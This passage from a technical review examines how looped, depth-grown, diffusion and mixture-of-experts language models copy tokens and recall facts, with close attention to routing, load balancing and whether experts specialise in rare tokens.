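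They suggest that the similarities come from reading text in order. Whatever its components, a model must reach the end of a name before it can recognise the whole name and start using stored information about it.

### Looped and depth-grown transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before making a prediction. A depth-grown transformer starts training with a few layers and adds more by copying existing ones, and each copy then trains separately. Both keep ordinary attention, so the main question is how much they rely on it.

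*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared a standard, a looped and a depth-grown model, each with 36 layers' worth of processing and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The looped model had 28 distinct layers and used eight of them twice. The researchers replaced the output of induction heads with its average, except for heads that also ranked among the top 2% of function vector heads. When they did this to enough heads, the looped and grown models declined more than the standard model, both at learning from examples and at predicting later tokens better than early ones.

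Many of the grown model's induction heads come from copying layers. Its 12 strongest descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 descend from only two of those four. In the looped model, strong induction heads appear at matching places in both passes through the shared block. The average score of its best induction heads was close to the standard model's, although the two models again differed in how much they relied on these heads.

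Models that rely more on context may memorise less. The researchers trained smaller models on labelled characters, in a task like Chan and colleagues'. When the models could either use the examples or memorise the labels, looped and grown models remained better at using the examples but memorised fewer labels than a standard model of the same depth. The grown model's results were close to those of the four-layer model it started from, so part of the effect may come from starting with fewer layers.

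If language models show the same trade-off, looping should help them copy a rare name that recurs in a text but hurt their recall of a rare fact that the text doesn't contain. The study tested neither prediction because it did not sort words or facts by frequency.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and generates text by gradually revealing hidden tokens. Its attention works in both directions, so in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the position of "Merkel" can attend to "mother tongue", which it can't do in a standard left-to-right model. Diffusion models are therefore useful for testing whether reading order shapes recall.

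Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced how LLaDA-8B recalls facts and repeated the main analysis in Dream-7B. They hid the subject of each fact, so the model no longer gave the answer, then restored internal states at the subject's position. When they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, recovery of the answer peaked at layers 0 to 8 and again at layers 18 to 25, counting from 0.

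The early layers retrieve the fact, and the layers at the later peak pass it on rather than retrieve it again. Restoring the early layers recovered 95% of the answer's lost probability, but only 2% if the researchers kept the later layers corrupted. Restoring the later layers worked equally well whether or not the early ones were corrupted.

The team then restored different parts of the early block.

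| Restored at the subject's position | Share of lost probability recovered |
|---|---|
| Layer-0 attention | 0.238 |
| Layer-0 MLP | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Layer-0 attention and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention in the first layer combines the subject with the wording of the question, and that the next eight MLPs use the result to look up the fact. The table fits this account but does not establish that the MLPs depend on attention. The separate effects of attention and the MLPs add up to 1.02, slightly more than the two recover together. The restored MLP outputs come from a run in which attention worked normally, so they already include whatever attention contributed.

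Other interventions provide better support. The researchers limited which tokens the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. Attending only to the words that state the relation, such as "mother tongue", preserved 84% of that layer's attention effect, while attending only to the subject's own tokens preserved 21%. They also used the vectors at the subject's position to search a collection of 5,528 facts. After they subtracted what first-layer attention had brought from the relation's words, the search could still find the right subject, but it picked the right one of that subject's four facts no more often than chance. Inserting information about a different relation steered the search towards that relation.

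In GPT-style models, early processing at the subject's position mostly adds general attributes, and later attention selects one. In diffusion models, the question seems to affect the subject's representation from the first layer. Both use early MLPs at the subject's position, but those MLPs receive different information. This supports the Mamba study's suggestion that reading order shapes recall, although diffusion models also differ from standard ones in how they are trained.

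Editing LLaDA to change its answer to a question about a subject did not help it name the subject when given the new answer. It scored 22.5% on this reverse task, compared with 22.4% before the edit. Adding a separate edit for the reverse direction raised the score to 42.0%. The search experiment drew its facts from PopQA, a dataset with many obscure subjects, but the main results don't compare obscure subjects with popular ones.

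### The architectures compared

The table includes standard transformers for reference.

| Architecture | Copying mechanism | Recall mechanism | Token frequency varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Previous-token heads, then induction heads | Early and middle MLPs at the name, then mostly attention | Yes, for copying; circuits for rarer and commoner words do nearly the same job |
| Gated convolution | Weak, because weights depend only on distance | No causal test in these studies | Yes, by word pair; the deficit is largest for rare pairs |
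| State-space and other recurrent models | In small Mambas, a short convolution and then the state; in large models, gather and aggregate heads | In Mamba, early and middle layers at the name, with no component limited to that stage | Yes, by word pair, for copying; not for facts |
| Hybrid | Attention heads do much of the aggregating | No causal test of location; knowledge scores mostly survive the loss of retrieval heads | Only as a statistical control |
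| Looped or depth-grown transformer | Induction heads, repeated across passes or copied layers | No causal test in text; weaker memory for image labels | No |
| Masked diffusion model | No causal test in these studies | First-layer attention and MLPs 1 to 8 at the subject | No |

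## Mixture-of-experts models, where routing is built in

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, and a trained component called a router chooses which part. This design inspired the modular hypothesis of Liu and colleagues. A model can have separate parts without reserving any for rare tokens, but if any language model does have a separate module for them, it should be easiest to find here, because researchers can record which parts process each token.

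### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual single MLP with several, called experts. The router has a vector rᵢ for each expert and computes a score, x · rᵢ, from the residual stream x at the token's position. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the stream:

MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …, with gᵢ = 0 for experts that were not chosen

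Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores for a token are 2.0, 0.5, 1.3 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 run, and a softmax over their two scores gives them weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The next token might go to experts 2 and 4. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. All tokens still use the same attention heads, so at most part of a rare token's path through the model could be exclusive to it.

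Two models feature in much of the research. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. OLMoE, whose training data and checkpoints are public, has 64 and uses eight.

### How load balancing limits specialisation

Without a corrective, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, according to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026). The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven use, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives as

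penalty = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. If four experts each get a quarter of the tokens and of the probability, the penalty is 1. If one gets 70% of both and the others get 10% each, it is 2.08. Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the ordinary loss. A newer method replaces the penalty by raising the scores of underused experts and lowering those of overused ones.

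Both methods make it less likely that an expert will process only rare tokens. In OLMoE, the average expert processes 8/64, or 12.5%, of all tokens. An expert reserved for tokens that make up 1% of the text would have less than a twelfth of that load, and balancing would push the router to send it more. To keep its load near the average, the expert would have to process a very large number of different rare tokens or process other tokens too. But balancing is imperfect. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) found that some OLMoE experts received more than seven times the average load on test data, so others must have received much less.

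The effect also depends on how much text the penalty covers. If it applies to a few sequences at a time and they all contain code, the router has to spread code over every expert. *ST-MoE* (2022) offers this as a reason why its multilingual model had experts for proper names and numbers but none for particular languages. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) tested the idea in models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters. Balancing over the whole training batch instead of small portions of it led to clearer specialisation by subject and better performance.

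### What experts specialise in

Early studies found that experts specialise mostly in particular tokens. In *OpenMoE* (2024), the router sent the token "ed" to the same few experts whatever word it belonged to, and "can", "will" and "would" shared an expert. These assignments settled early in training. Experts had some preference for particular languages but little for subjects. A DeepSeek model also routed by token, but Mixtral did so much less. *OpenMoE* suggests that Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of the MLPs in an ordinary model and stayed similar.

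Routing carries a lot of information about tokens. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used only the choice of experts to reconstruct 91.2% of the tokens in short passages. But context also affects routing. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that token identity dominates routing near the input but not in the middle layers.

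Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. One language model described each expert from the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest, and a second model could usually use the description to recognise other passages that activated the expert. The team then wrote prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. Since only eight experts run on each token, this mainly shows that the router selected that expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. An average expert is left out 87.5% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the router avoids experts on prompts that don't match their descriptions.

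In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied neurons inside the experts of six models. They ranked the neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output and kept the top 6.25% for each of several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%.

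Neurons that belonged to only one domain's set were concentrated in certain experts. On average, 13% to 23% of experts contained 66% to 83% of a domain's exclusive neurons, depending on the model. The router favoured these experts for text from that domain, but they also contained neurons for other domains, so specialisation by subject only partly follows the boundaries between experts. The sets also depended on format. Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same kind of content shared only 35% of their neurons, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format. This strengthens the same concern about Han and colleagues' groups of neurons in ordinary models.

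### Where rare tokens go

The closest evidence on rare tokens comes from research on compressing models. Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, wanted to know which experts need to have their weights stored most precisely. They analysed a simplified model in which one token determines the right answer. This token is of a rare type in a share α of the examples and of a common type in the rest. After training, experts for the common type respond more strongly than experts for the rare type, by a factor of at least

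(1 − 2α) / 2α

which is 4 when α is 0.1. The lengths of their router vectors also grow more. The proof assumes that each expert already favours one type at the start, so it doesn't explain how an expert for rare tokens would arise.

Chowdhury and colleagues then examined the first layer of Mixtral 8x7B. The expert with the shortest router vector responded to parts of unusual words, such as "tit" in "Tenochtitlán", "co" in "Morocco" and "ers" in "Stragglers". The expert with the longest router vector responded to common words such as "to", "in" and "that". *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) found a similar contrast in the first layer of OLMoE, where some experts responded to pieces such as "ach" and "erry" and others to words such as "the" and "this".

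Both studies describe these as experts for less frequent tokens, but neither reports how often the tokens occur. "Tenochtitlán" is a rare word, whereas "co" and "ers" appear in many words and may be common tokens. The experts might therefore specialise in word fragments. In an early layer of OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues found an expert that does this, responding to chemical endings such as "amine" in "glutamine". Such experts could still help with rare words, because tokenizers tend to split them into pieces. Comparing rare and common whole words would separate the effect of rarity from that of fragmentation.

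Some experts appear to specialise in very rare subjects. Herbst and colleagues describe one in Qwen3-30B-A3B that responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE that completes the rules of role-playing games. But the Qwen model uses about 6% of its experts for each token, so an average expert processes about 6% of all tokens. Text about Iranian districts can only be a tiny fraction of that. Unless the expert is almost never used, the description covers only its strongest responses and omits most of the tokens it processes.

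Other results suggest that less common tokens are spread across experts. *Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* (2026) studied a translation model with 32 experts per layer. It found that by layer 3 many experts received the same very common tokens, such as commas and articles, and differed mainly in which less common tokens they received.

Rare tokens also tend to use more experts when the model can vary the number. *ReMoE* (2024) reports this for a small model, in which "©" activated more experts than "the". *ProbMoE* (2026) found that the number changes gradually with frequency, without dividing tokens into distinct groups. *LD-MoLE* (2025) reports the same tendency for small experts added during fine-tuning, but its figure covers only the 200 most common tokens. These results favour gradual specialisation but don't rule out an expert specifically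 for rare tokens.

### Whether routing is less stable for rare tokens

If the router keeps changing where it sends a token during training, each expert receives only some of the token's occurrences. Su, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaskMoE* that this harms infrequent tokens most. If the router spread a token's 1,000 occurrences evenly across 64 experts, each expert would receive only about 16, while a common token would still give every expert plenty of examples.

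Estimates of how much routing changes during training vary widely. *StableMoE* (2022) found that, in one early design, 40.9% of tokens had not settled on an expert after a fifth of training. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that up to about 80% of the router's choices matched its final ones 40% of the way through training, compared with 12.5% by chance. In the small models of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the top expert changed for fewer than 25% of tokens between steps 400 and 600. None of these figures separates rare tokens from common ones, so it is not known whether rare tokens are routed less stably.

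*GW-MoE* (2024) lists the tokens for which the router was most often uncertain which experts to choose, and in one model these were mostly common words such as "to" and "of". This is weak evidence against what Su and colleagues propose, because the list ranks tokens by the total number of times the router was uncertain. Common words would therefore come first even if the router were equally uncertain about every token. Rare tokens, by contrast, may look more consistently routed than they are, because a token that appears only twice in a sample can't be spread over many experts. The OpenMoE team left tokens with 128 or fewer occurrences out of one analysis for a related reason.

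### What happens when experts are removed

No study in this group has removed the experts that rare tokens use and compared the effect on rare and common tokens. The closest is *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which removed experts from one OLMoE layer at a time and measured the loss at 500 token positions. Even removing seven of the eight active experts raised the median loss by less than 0.02 nats in every layer tested. In the last layer, however, the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats at the worst-affected 5% of positions. The next token may be rare at these positions, but the study did not sort them by token frequency. Testing this would require a larger sample, since there are only about 25 such positions, and a comparison with common tokens that are equally hard to predict.

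*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed single experts associated with concepts such as religion and clock times. This did not reliably harm performance on the concept more than removing a comparable expert did, perhaps because other experts compensated.

Removing many experts does more damage. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found that performance fell by more than 10% when a model kept only the most-used 75% of its experts. But a rarely used expert does not necessarily specialise in rare tokens. An expert that handles 10,000 different tokens, each making up a millionth of the text, is used as often as one that handles a single token making up 1% of the text.

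Chowdhury and colleagues' compression results provide only indirect evidence. They stored Mixtral's expert weights at an average of 2.5 bits each, with more precision for experts with short router vectors. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 68.4%, compared with 67.5% for a method that favours frequently used experts. In the larger Mixtral 8x22B, the method favouring frequently used experts scored higher, at 60.7% compared with 60.1%. None of these benchmarks specifically measures performance on rare words.

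### Whether rare tokens need routing

Liu suggests that mixture-of-experts routing "may be unnecessary" for rare tokens, because an ordinary transformer can already use all its neurons for any token. His evidence comes only from GPT-2 XL and Pythia, which have no experts, and his tests could not rule out selective attention routes to the plateau neurons. Ordinary transformers predict rare tokens without expert routing, so it is not strictly necessary. Testing whether it would help requires comparing models that route tokens in different ways.

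Su and colleagues made such a comparison by training models with 64 experts in the last layer and limiting how many each token could use. They chose the permitted experts at random before training. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

| Experts available to frequent tokens | Experts available to infrequent tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 6.618 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.566 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.558 |
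| 64 | 1 | 6.549 |
| 8 | 1 | 6.506 |

Restricting only the infrequent tokens to one expert lowered perplexity from 6.618 to 6.549, about 1%. This suggests that how a model routes less common tokens matters. However, the study counts every token as infrequent except the most common ones that together make up 40% of the training text. Most ordinary words therefore count as infrequent, and the results don't show how much the truly rare ones gained. The random assignment also gives each expert an arbitrary mixture of tokens, so the benefit must come from sending a token to the same expert every time. The experiment is therefore not evidence for a rare-token module.

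These studies also differ from Liu's in that a router responds to the token the model is reading, while the plateau neurons affect the token it is about to predict. Ranking OLMoE's last-layer neurons by their effect on rare-token loss would show whether the strongest ones are concentrated in a few experts, and whether the router selects those experts more often just before a rare token.
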